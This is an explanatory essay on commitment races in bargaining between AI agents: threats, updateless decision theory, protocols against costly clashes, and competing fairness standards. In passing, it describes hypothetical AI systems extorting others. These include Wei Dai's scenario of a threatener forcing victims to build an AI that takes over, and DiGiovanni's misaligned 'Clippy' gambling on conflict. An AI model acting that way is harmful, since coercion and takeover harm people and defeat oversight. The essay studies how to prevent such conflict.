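Yudkowsky came to this view through the prisoner's dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect, so he looked for a decision theory that would let them cooperate. He recommends being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9.

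DiGiovanni objects to this comparison in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to get there. In Chicken and the ultimatum game, the players also disagree about which outcome to aim for. Better coordination helps them avoid a crash only if they can settle who will swerve.

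### The same argument from the threatener's side

DiGiovanni's main objection, which he also made to Kokotajlo's proposed agent, is that a threatener can reason the same way as a refuser. Each can decline to adapt and count on the other to adapt instead.

The table shows the parallel between the two sides. Refusing can do better than being flexible only if some threateners would otherwise adapt to the flexible target by committing. Committing unconditionally does better than being cautious only if some targets are flexible. Each side wants the other to adapt to its policy, and if neither adapts, they get −2 and −10. DiGiovanni concludes that two such agents are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to drive straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they may start with different estimates of that likelihood.

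Kokotajlo agrees that people who want to exploit others and people who want to protect themselves both gain by committing before they think about what the other side will do.

DiGiovanni doubts that almost all capable agents would come to bargain in the same way, though a collision would be unlikely if they did. Agents might have to make important bargains before they were very capable, especially if they were racing to commit. Two agents could also accept the same theory of rational choice but model a situation differently or notice different evidence. And the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with, so agents with different histories might learn different ways.

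One reader replied that agents don't need to think alike to avoid excessive demands. An agent might read its counterpart's code and see that it would reject a high demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni answered that code reading helps a greedy agent just as much, because its counterpart can see that it won't accept less. As for experience, an agent that expects to meet some greedy counterparts has a reason not to insist on fairness every time.

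Martín Soto describes the same difficulty as a trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). If you wait to see whether the other driver will swerve, you can always avoid a crash, but a driver who knows you are waiting can go straight and make you swerve. Soto sees no general rule for how much an agent should let its move depend on what others do. The best choice depends on what the agent believes about others before it has learned much about them, and agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

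### Punishing refusal itself

In a discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Soto presented Yudkowsky with a stronger version of the objection. Suppose a responder considers $5 fair and rejects greedier demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Another player could check for this policy and punish it more severely the further $5 is from that player's own idea of a fair share. A responder who adapted to this punishment would change its mind about what is fair.

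Soto found this argument less appealing than Yudkowsky's, but thought it had some force for the same reason. The responder's policy is meant to influence a player who will adapt to it, and the punisher's policy is meant to influence a responder who will adapt to the punisher's policy. Whether to hold firm or give way depends on whether you think the other side is reasoning one level below or above you.

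Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would bargain by choosing a level of sophistication, with $9 going to whoever chose the highest. He expected them to use policies that gave neither side a reason to try to outdo the other in this way. If he met someone who insisted on playing like that, he said, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level of sophistication they chose.

Soto replied that it would also be bad for Yudkowsky, who would lose the dollar he could have had. He also thought that not wanting to reward sophistication was itself an idea of fairness, applied to ways of bargaining instead of shares, and asked why most advanced agents should have it. A new AI system might believe that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever they found, which would give it a reason to be stubborn.

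Yudkowsky's answer shows that an agent can always refuse to reward such a player. If the agent refuses at every level, the player can't profit however many levels it adds, but it can still carry out its threat. In the running example, a threatener that punishes refusal is an unconditional threatener with a more elaborate plan, and when it meets a refuser they still get −2 and −10. The answer therefore doesn't explain why such threateners should be rare, which was Soto's question.

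### Which side might have the advantage

Even if the two sides' arguments mirror each other, their circumstances usually differ. One difference that favours refusers is that a threatener can always leave a target alone and get 0. Unconditional commitment is a gamble that does better than caution only if there are more than half as many flexible targets as refusers. It would therefore never do better if every target were either a yielder or a refuser.

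Kokotajlo thinks few agents will start out as pure best-responders. People have inherited defences against exploitation, such as anger and a desire for revenge, and cultures have developed ideas of fairness that help people with different interests get along. AI systems may learn similar defences. Once an agent understands commitment races, it has a reason to stop being a best-responder. If enough others have these defences, an aggressive agent will waste its resources on fights, and others might join forces against it before it acts.

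DiGiovanni, despite his objections, expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an excessive one. Dutta's economic model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* suggests another reason for moderation. Negotiators in the model can back down from their demands but lose something by doing so. The other side holds firm if backing down would leave it almost nothing, while a more modest demand weakens its commitment. The model assumes that backing down is possible, so it offers less reassurance about devices that nobody can stop.

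Other differences favour threateners. In the running example, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10 when a threat fails, so the target has more to lose in a blind confrontation. The threatener also decides whom to approach and when, and it can commit before the target knows the threatener exists. A larger potential gain also makes threats worth making at lower odds of success. If yielding transferred 40 instead of 4, the threatener would come out ahead on average even if only one target in 20 gave in.

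Wei Dai doubts that people's defences are as good as Kokotajlo suggests. He points out that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often and that the heroes of popular films give in to threats. If AI systems learn from people or defer to them, they may be no better at resisting threats. He also thinks future exploiters could take much more from their victims. Human exploiters need to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas an advanced threatener could demand that its victims build an AI system that serves it and let that system take over. Kokotajlo shares some of these worries, but says that society mostly functions despite people's weaknesses.

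People may not exploit the power to commit as fully as theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran an ultimatum game in which responders could bind themselves before seeing an offer. A responder who alone has this power can effectively make a final demand, just as an ordinary proposer can. The responders used the power, but they demanded less than actual proposers did. This is mildly encouraging about human bargainers, though it doesn't show how a determined extortionist would behave.

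Natural selection, or competition among AI systems, might also favour one side, but Soto couldn't tell which. An agent that commits early and never adapts wins a lot when others give way and loses heavily when they don't. He compares it to a gambler who maximises average winnings with very risky bets and may go broke before a more careful gambler does. An agent that always adapts avoids these heavy losses but may lose most of its resources to exploiters. The gambler comparison applies to strict refusers as well as unconditional threateners, because both bet that the other side will adapt.

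### Refusing to look

If an early commitment works only when the target learns of it, the target might do better not to find out. A driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. In the table's terms, a target that can't tell unconditional threateners from cautious ones can't be flexible, because it has to treat them alike. If the threateners can see that it will refuse them all, committing first won't help them.

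Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would commit first. Two players demanded shares of a sum in turn, and the second could commit beforehand to not seeing the first player's demand. In a game like this, if there is $10 to divide and both players get nothing when their demands total more than $10, a second player who sees a demand for $9 does best to ask for $1. The first player can't rely on that response if the second player won't see the demand. Participants did learn to commit to not seeing it, but only after a long time.

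Kokotajlo pointed out that a blindfold in a game of Chicken blocks only the wearer's view. The other driver still has to see it, so wearing one is itself a kind of commitment to act on what you already believe, in the hope that others will adapt. Two blindfolded drivers can also crash if each believes the other will swerve.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that deliberate ignorance removes the need to hurry. The agents learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. Each can take as long as it likes to decide what to demand, provided it commits before simulating the other. It then learns of any threat too late to be influenced by it. Both agents could still demand too much.

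The post proposes a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose each agent claims 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Without the extra penalty, an agent could safely claim 70 percent, because it would keep 49 percent at worst. The scheme works well if the claims are close, but much less of the pie survives if they aren't.

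The author later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its refusal policy, under which it would yield to anyone who became unyielding before they could have known about the exception. This is a more careful version of the flexible target's policy. The exception seems harmless, since nobody could decide to become unyielding because of it, and it would spare the agent some damaging fights. But if many agents added it, those who had blindly made themselves unyielding would do well, and the race might start again.

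Another participant had already suggested a different reason the race might end fairly, which is that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. If targets suspect that most unyielding agents were once ordinary agents seeking an advantage, they will refuse them all, and becoming unyielding will no longer help. After finding the flaw in their own argument, the author thought this one might be better. It still works only if the earlier, simpler agent has some idea how its more sophisticated targets will respond. The author first thought this was impossible, but then suggested that a complex mind might decide by simple rules that others could imagine.

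In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a rational agent should ever need to avoid information. He argued that such an agent could learn about a commitment and still respond as it would have wanted to beforehand. The knowledge could harm the agent only if someone punished it for knowing, and whoever did so would lose by it. Soto agreed that an agent can learn something without acting on it, but said that it still has to decide in advance which information to act on, before it knows which information would help it and which would let others exploit it.

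It is also hard to avoid learning about an opponent through reasoning alone, since, as Soto points out, even thinking about the basic incentives in a game tells you something about how your opponent will play. An agent that tried to commit before learning any of this might do so after a few seconds' thought, with very little idea of what it was missing. Kokotajlo suggests a milder precaution, which is to keep learning in general but put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until the agent has a better theory of bargaining. This seems sensible if the agent can keep the two subjects apart and nobody threatens it in the meantime.

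### The boomerang protocol

Another approach is to let agents commit quickly but give them time to reconsider. Under a proposal called the boomerang protocol, the parties register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, during which its maker can withdraw it. In Chicken, this is like a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window and having it come back once, with a last chance to catch it.

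The delay would achieve little if an agent could prove early that it wouldn't withdraw, because the agents would then race to prove it. Each agent therefore submits its final decision in scrambled form and reveals it only after the deadline. Anyone who learns the decision beforehand can cancel the commitment, so revealing it to an opponent early is risky. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own deadline is later than the other's.

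Suppose Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before noticing her commitment. The delay is one minute. Bob can submit a decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't, and Alice can submit a decision to go ahead. In the proposal's example, Alice then drives straight and gains 10, while Bob swerves and loses 20. Each would have lost 100 in a crash.

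An additional rule lets them look for a better outcome. An agent whose deadline comes first may also make its decision depend on a later agent's, if the later agent allows it. Bob could offer to stop his car, pay Alice 1 and publicly declare that she is the tougher driver, on condition that she withdraws her commitment. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose only 1.

The protocol helps a refuser who registers first. If a threatener then commits without having seen the refusal, it has time to find out and withdraw, so both get 0 instead of −2 and −10. But if the threatener registers first, everyone expects the target to give way, and the payoffs are 4 and −4. The protocol makes accidental collisions less likely, but registering first is still an advantage. The protocol also can't force the second party to withdraw, and one that wants a reputation for ruthlessness might not.

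The hardest part would be getting agents to use the protocol. It works only if committing elsewhere is more difficult or less convincing, and a threatener that can build its own commitment device has little reason to accept a delay. Even on the shared system, an agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit the scrambled version. Its opponent would then have good reason to believe the announcement but no proof it could use to cancel the commitment.

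## Deciding as one would have committed in advance

Suppose a threatened agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before the threat, and then does that. A threatener who can predict this has no more reason to threaten it than to threaten an agent that bound itself to refuse years ago. In a discussion of commitment races, one participant compared this to travelling back in time and making the commitment with the intelligence you have now. If this works, agents don't need to hurry to make important commitments while they are still young and ignorant.

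### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, turns this idea into a general rule. An agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to various possibilities before it observes anything. It uses the prior to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each observation it might make. The best policy is the one with the highest average payoff across all the possibilities the agent started with, including those it now knows to be false. The agent still notices evidence, but it judges its options by the prior, whereas most theories tell it to revise these probabilities as evidence comes in and choose whatever then looks best.

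*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being who can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that updates on the coin refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, compared with nothing for refusing, so a UDT agent pays.

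In Dai's first version of the theory, an agent chose only its response to the current observation, so it could fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing each time which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Under the first version, the agent presses red if it thinks it has less than a one-in-three chance of pressing green on the other attempt. Under Dai's second version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it presses green both times.

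### How an updateless agent handles a threat

In the running example, suppose the target's prior is that every threatener will predict its policy and threaten only if it would yield. A policy of yielding then loses 4, and a policy of refusing loses nothing. The target would therefore refuse even if a threat somehow arrived, because it would still judge its policy by that prior.

UDT doesn't guarantee refusal, though. A target following UDT yields if it initially believes that the share of threateners who can't be deterred is above the same 40 percent threshold. It will keep yielding even if it later learns that such threateners are rare, unless its policy allows for that discovery.

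*Blackmail, continued*, a 2014 LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion about a prosecutor who might make examples of people who resist his threats. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, punishing UDT agents wouldn't frighten anyone else, so the prosecutor wouldn't bother to threaten them. Since people aren't like that, he will threaten them anyway, and even a perfect UDT agent must apparently give in sometimes.

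The theory can also produce bullies. An updateless threatener commits unconditionally if its prior gives a high enough probability that a target is flexible. It then carries out its threats against any refusers it meets, for the same reason that an updateless refuser doesn't yield.

### Learning by looking and learning by thinking

An agent can be updateless about what it observes without being updateless about what it works out by reasoning. Soto illustrates the difference with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. If you haven't calculated the digit, the answer is as uncertain to you as a coin toss, and you would want to be someone who pays. Once you have calculated it, you have to decide whether to judge your policy by what you believed before the calculation.

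This matters for threats because an agent may work out what its counterpart will do without seeing it. Suppose an agent playing Chicken treats the results of its reasoning as ordinary evidence and deduces that the other driver will go straight whatever happens. It then swerves, because that is its best response. A driver who foresees this has a reason to commit to going straight, so the agent's willingness to yield again makes it a target.

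Being updateless about reasoning too would prevent this, but the agent would then have to rely on the beliefs it had before it did much thinking. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" because those beliefs can be almost anything. For example, the agent might not yet have worked out whether threateners respond to incentives.

One of Soto's readers found this so unappealing that he preferred an agent that updates on all its reasoning and stays updateless only about observations. Such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly. It does badly in cases like the digit of pi, but the reader didn't expect many such cases, and he thought the agent could use an ordinary binding device when it foresaw one. He asked for a realistic bargaining case in which being updateless about logic would help, since Soto's examples seemed to him to show that it leads to terrible decisions.

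Soto had two objections. The first was that philosophers, following W. V. Quine, have doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between facts of logic and facts about the world, though he was willing to suppose that advanced agents would all draw it in the same place. He worried more that other agents wouldn't show the same restraint and would exploit those that did. A binding device wouldn't solve this, because the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything.

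The reader's proposal is to give way after deducing that the threatener has committed. This is the best response to a threatener who would have committed whatever the target was like. It harms the target only when the threatener committed because they expected the target to make that deduction and give way.

Demski and colleagues suggest how an agent might treat these cases differently. In their variation on counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased, and Omega shows you some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would do after each set of tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair. In both versions, a UDT agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction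 takes it into account.

Applied to threats, this would mean that an agent who learns a threatener has bound itself acts on that knowledge only if the threatener's decision didn't depend on the agent's. That is close to Samin's advice to swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody set rolling. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an agent treat its own reasoning this way, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

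### Which earlier self?

An agent that asks what it would have committed to has to imagine an earlier self with its present intelligence. In the discussion of commitment races, a sceptic asked how much of the agent's present knowledge that earlier self should have. Intelligence includes what a person has learned from experience, such as how often people make threats and how they behave when someone refuses.

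In the running example, suppose a target once believed that one threatener in ten was undeterrable, but has since learned that half of them are. An earlier self who didn't know this would refuse, expecting to lose 1 on average instead of the 4 lost by yielding. If we imagine that the earlier self did know, it would yield, because refusing would lose 5 on average. If the imagined self also knows that this particular threatener has set an unstoppable bomb, it will always yield, which gives threateners a reason to set such bombs.

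The sceptic had heard several proposals for how much the earlier self should know, and thought they all failed. If it knows too much, it gives in to whatever has already happened and other people can bully it, but if it knows too little, it makes commitments that look stupid in hindsight. UDT's defender still saw no drawback in theory, but conceded that the full calculation was too much work and that real agents would mostly rely on rules of thumb learned from experience.

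### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent's starting beliefs can omit a possibility entirely, which is different from treating it as unlikely. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility after choosing a policy.

Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who foresees her policy and chooses the best response to it. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. If she thinks all predictors are like this, she should always drive straight, because the predictor will foresee it and swerve. But some predictors might be "crazy" and drive straight whatever she does. If a fraction c of predictors are crazy, always driving straight loses Alice 10c on average, while swerving whenever the predictor drives straight loses her 1. She should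 therefore be willing to swerve if more than one in ten predictors are crazy.

Suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees a predictor drive straight. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her original policy and crashes into any crazy predictor she meets. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy predictors at the start, and follows the best policy under that prior. If she would have considered the two kinds of predictor equally likely, always driving straight would lose her 5 on average, so she swerves. She remains updateless because she doesn't treat the predictor's driving straight as evidence that it is crazy.

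This makes her exploitable. A normal predictor can foresee that driving straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it drives straight. She loses 1, while a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy according to its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

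They don't settle how an agent should choose its revised prior. One popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when a new one is added. Some philosophers object that a discovery may be relevant to those odds. The rule also doesn't give Alice the probability of the new possibility, which she needs.

Open-mindedness removes one danger of committing early. DiGiovanni grants in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that it would save an agent whose demand clashed with another's only because it had never considered some impartial way of dividing the gains. But it doesn't make an agent less stubborn about possibilities it has already considered. If Alice has known about crazy predictors all along and thinks they make up 5 percent, she drives straight and crashes whenever she meets one.

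An open-minded agent may still have a motive to lock in a policy and become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### When both sides are updateless

Two updateless agents who each ignore the other's demand are playing the simultaneous game of Chicken that DiGiovanni described. If both drivers in that game start out 95 percent sure that the other will swerve, they both drive straight and crash. Neither driver has overlooked anything, and both may be rational by the standards of UDT.

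Soto calls the underlying problem "trapped priors". An updateless agent uses its prior, the beliefs it starts with, to decide which later discoveries may affect what it does. If those beliefs are badly wrong and lead it to ignore a certain kind of discovery, no discovery of that kind can correct its behaviour. One reader objected that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of updating if that looks best. Soto agreed but replied that the agent has to make that choice using its prior and can't later change its mind about which kinds of updating are wise.

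This difficulty remains even if Yudkowsky is right that a rational agent never has to avoid information. Soto told him that agents afraid of learning things were only an illustration. The two overconfident drivers could watch each other the whole way and still crash, because their priors lead them to ignore what they see when they steer.

Soto takes Yudkowsky to expect that superintelligent agents will be clever enough to coordinate anyway. It is usually sensible to assume that such agents could do things that seem impossible to people, but Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that get harder as you improve, such as beating a copy of yourself. He thinks bargaining may be more like the second kind. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a bit more. Cooperation might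 still improve faster than trickery, though Soto considers that an extra assumption.

### Thinking about the other side last

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that agents commit before simulating each other, which is a more practical way to combine thinking with commitment. In effect, such an agent is updateless about its simulation of the other agent and updates on everything else, so it can bargain with a well-informed prior.

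The post assumes that agents are under little time pressure. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side, and before its own deliberations become too large for the other side to simulate. Neither deadline seems urgent for the agents the post discusses, which are superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that interact only by simulating each other. That assumption would be of little help to a target who has just received a ransom note.

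The post also assumes that an agent has no power of its own if it is so simple that just thinking about it reveals its ultimatum. If a more intelligent being made such an agent as a bargaining tool, the negotiation is really with its maker. The post further assumes that superintelligences can guess each other's demands well enough to keep any overlap small.

In April 2025 the author added another assumption, that an agent can decide what to demand without accidentally imagining its counterpart accurately enough to be swayed by it, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. Three days later the author found the potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed penalties might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, but no longer claimed that resisting the counterpart's influence was easy.

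### The missing derivation

Defenders of refusal often say that a systematic theory of rational choice recommends it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* covers the family of theories that includes UDT and functional decision theory. It suggests that an agent could gain a reputation for following an algorithm that never gives in to blackmail, or one that refuses an offer of $4 out of $10 with 17 percent probability. That figure matches Yudkowsky's bargaining rule, which assumes that an even split is fair. Nobody seems to have derived either that rule or a blanket policy of refusal from a general theory of choice.

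Dai asked Samin whether he could formalise such a theory well enough to derive his results mathematically. Another participant recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists major problems he had worked on before largely leaving the field. One is how people, who can't inspect their own source code, should reason about correlations between their decisions and those of others. Another is how to define what would follow if an agent's reasoning led to a different choice, and whether any such definition leads to reasonable decisions. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list and considered most "wide open".

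*Understanding Trust* addresses a different question, whether an agent would prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent following the second version of UDT never strictly prefers to. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. They assume that the same behaviour always earns the same payoff, so the modification can't be an improvement. For the first version they need further assumptions, including one that comes close to requiring the agent to know how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are.

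This gives some support to the claim that an updateless agent doesn't need to lock in its policy. But the assumption about payoffs excludes cases where locking in a refusal makes it more credible to others, which is one of the main reasons to use a binding device. The theorems also don't determine whether the agent refuses, since an updateless agent whose prior leads it to give in to every threat wouldn't want to modify itself either.

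Researchers are still developing the theory. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited in May 2026, lists two later posts by Demski, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and *Geometric UDT* (2025). No one appears to have published a derivation of the refusal results since.

The running example suggests why a derivation of refusal is hard to find. If targets refuse and threateners are cautious, neither side gains by changing its policy alone. The same is true if targets yield and threateners commit unconditionally. Under UDT, each side chooses the best policy given its prior, and different priors can support either outcome. Deriving refusal would therefore require explaining why rational agents should start with beliefs that favour the first outcome. One of Soto's readers concluded that what people want from decision theory can be achieved only in very simple situations,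 such as those with a single player. Soto agreed that the obstacle is fundamental, but thought that solutions tailored to the situation agents are actually in might greatly reduce it.

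## When two refusers disagree about what is fair

Even if every agent refused excessive demands and wanted no more than its fair share, two of them could still end up fighting because they disagreed about which demands were excessive. This could happen to the two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* that punish bullying. One might consider it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. These are standard mathematical rules for dividing the gains from a deal, and they sometimes give different answers.

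### Two standards of fairness

Suppose two laboratories share a machine that is free for ten hours. Each hour is worth 1 to whichever lab uses it, but the second lab has enough samples for only five hours. If they can't agree, neither uses it and both get 0.

The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what they would get with no deal. Five hours each gives a product of 25, while six and four gives 24, so the Nash solution is (5, 5).

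Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution starts from the most each side could hope to get, which is 10 hours for the first lab and 5 for the second. It gives each side the same fraction of its maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the fraction is two thirds, so the first lab gets about 6.67 hours and the second about 3.33.

Both answers are reasonable. A supporter of Nash can argue that the second lab's shortage of samples only rules out divisions that would have been worse than (5, 5), so it shouldn't affect the result. A supporter of Kalai–Smorodinsky can reply that an even split gives the second lab all the hours it can use and the first lab only half of what it can use. If both labs could use all ten hours, the two rules would agree on five each.

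Suppose the first lab considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair and the second prefers Nash's. Together they claim 11.67 hours, so if both refuse to take less, there is no deal. They do better if they sometimes accept demands they consider unfair, at the rates given by Yudkowsky's formula. The second lab thinks the first deserves 5 hours, so it accepts a demand for 6.67 just under 75 percent of the time. The first lab thinks the second deserves 3.33 hours, so it accepts a demand for 5 just under 67 percent of the time.

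| | Chance of a deal | First lab's average | Second lab's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flatly refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First lab demands 6.67 | 75% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second lab demands 5 | 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Even with probabilistic acceptance, the labs waste a quarter to a third of the machine's time on average, although neither is trying to exploit the other. They clash only because each believes in the standard that gives it more. If they swapped beliefs, they would claim only 8.33 hours between them and have time left over.

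### Yudkowsky's descending offers

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, by DiGiovanni, quotes a 2013 proposal by Yudkowsky for how such agents could compromise. Each side lists deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for the list's author and slightly worse for the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, the first deal gives each side 100, the second gives the author 98 and the other side 99, and the third gives them 96 and 98. The two sides work down their lists until they meet at a deal. If one side's idea of fairness is wildly skewed, they may never meet, in which case they don't cooperate.

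Suppose that for every hour a lab gives up in its list of offers, the other lab also loses a tenth of an hour. The first lab's offers start at (6.67, 3.33) and the second lab's at (5, 5), and the two lists meet at about (4.81, 3.15). The machine is then idle for about two hours, which is still less waste than random refusals would cause.

Each lab ends up with slightly less than the other thinks it deserves, so neither gains by exaggerating. If the first lab claimed eight hours, it would get about 4.67, and the second lab would lose much more, with its share falling to 1.67. Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant in which each new offer is exactly as good for the other side as the last one. The labs would then meet at (5, 3.33), and exaggerating would neither help nor hurt the lab that did it.

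DiGiovanni objects that an agent may expect to do better by staying out of the procedure. He imagines an AI system called Friendly, which has the values its makers intended, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and it doesn't mind conflict much. It also expects Friendly to demand more if the procedure removes the danger of a costly fight. So Clippy opts out before Friendly has committed to anything. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is overconfident, but its mistake would still lead to a fight if Friendly stood firm.

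Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if it stays out. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

### Would capable agents agree on one standard?

None of this would be necessary if all capable agents used the same standard of fairness. DiGiovanni considers when agents could solve the problem simply by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He grants, for the sake of argument, that all agents who want a symmetric solution, one that treats both sides alike, will choose the same one. Even then, he thinks the rule works only if almost every capable agent follows it or those who don't will adapt to those who do.

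He thinks that if agents have to commit before they can communicate, nearly all of them would adopt the rule only if they made decisions in the same way and realised it. Each could then treat its own choice of the rule as determining what the others choose. He finds this implausible, and he is no more confident that the remaining agents would adapt.

The two labs disagree even though both of their standards are symmetric, so even the assumption DiGiovanni grants can fail. He worries less about this than about agents that have a reason to reject every symmetric solution, so he isn't especially excited about research into more appealing symmetric solutions. His view seems right for an agent like Clippy. But honest disagreement can also destroy a lot of value, and a rule that both sides found more convincing would help prevent that.

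Yudkowsky is more optimistic about highly intelligent agents. One reader asked DiGiovanni why people couldn't leave these problems to future AI systems, which should be good at technical questions about bargaining. DiGiovanni agreed that some could wait, but he thought commitment races were subtle and unlike most of what an AI system would have learned to deal with. He also thought people might build bad commitments into early systems before those systems could work out anything better.

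Greater ability might not help much if Soto is right that bargaining gets harder as the players improve. A cleverer lab might find a better compromise, but it could also argue more persuasively for the standard of fairness that favours it.

Agents may not need to agree exactly on what is fair. If their demands overlap only slightly, penalties like those in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* might limit the damage. One of Soto's readers hoped that agents could agree on how to resolve conflicts of interest, even if they disagreed about particular cases. For example, the labs could average their two solutions and get about 5.83 and 4.17 hours. But they would need to agree on which standards to include, and a lab that expected averaging would have a reason to adopt a more extreme standard.

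No evidence settles this dispute, because nobody has seen such agents bargain. The agents seem more likely to converge if they can talk before committing, and least likely to converge in a commitment race.

### Fighting over something harmless

Agents who disagree about fairness may still be able to limit the damage from a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group where DiGiovanni works, devoted a research agenda to it in 2026. In the group's main examples, each side makes the same demands as before, and only the consequences of a clash change.

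In simulated conflict, for example, the parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. Two countries could similarly hold a lottery for a disputed territory, with each country's chance of winning it equal to its chance of winning a war. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. But the countries must agree on their chances of winning a war, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength.

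Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to limit the harm from threats. Suppose an AI agent manages someone's property, and the owner makes it care about something that doesn't matter, such as whether anyone tears up a particular blank sheet of paper. The agent cares about this as much as it does about the harm a threatener might otherwise do, so threatening to tear up the paper is just as effective as threatening that harm. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the owner loses only a sheet of paper.

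In the running example, suppose the threatener loses 1.9 by tearing up the paper, perhaps because the paper is hard to reach, and 2 by doing real harm. It then slightly prefers to threaten the paper. It still gains 4 if the agent yields, and the threat becomes worthwhile when the agent yields 32 percent of the time instead of 33. The agent's policy therefore deters threats almost as well as before, but the owner no longer loses 10 when a threat fails. This would be especially valuable to a refuser that sometimes meets threateners it can't deter.

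*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares adopting a surrogate goal with committing never to give in to threats. A surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to assess the underlying bargaining position.

However, the threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the paper. This may be hard to establish, because the owner would like the agent to ignore threats against the paper, and a threatener who suspected that it would ignore them could go back to threatening real harm. The version of surrogate goals in the research paper leaves the agent's response to real threats unchanged. Changing it could backfire if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence.

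### Playing a safer version of the same game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original model, people send representatives to play a game for them without knowing how they will play. The people can jointly tell their representatives to pursue different goals, so that the representatives play a new game with the same structure. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every outcome of the new game is at least as good for both sides as the matching outcome of the old one, and some outcome is better. Both sides can agree to such a change without predicting what will happen or saying what would be fair.

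This depends on two assumptions. The first is that players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each side must also be able to verify that the other's representative is pursuing the new goals, which may require looking closely at how it makes decisions.

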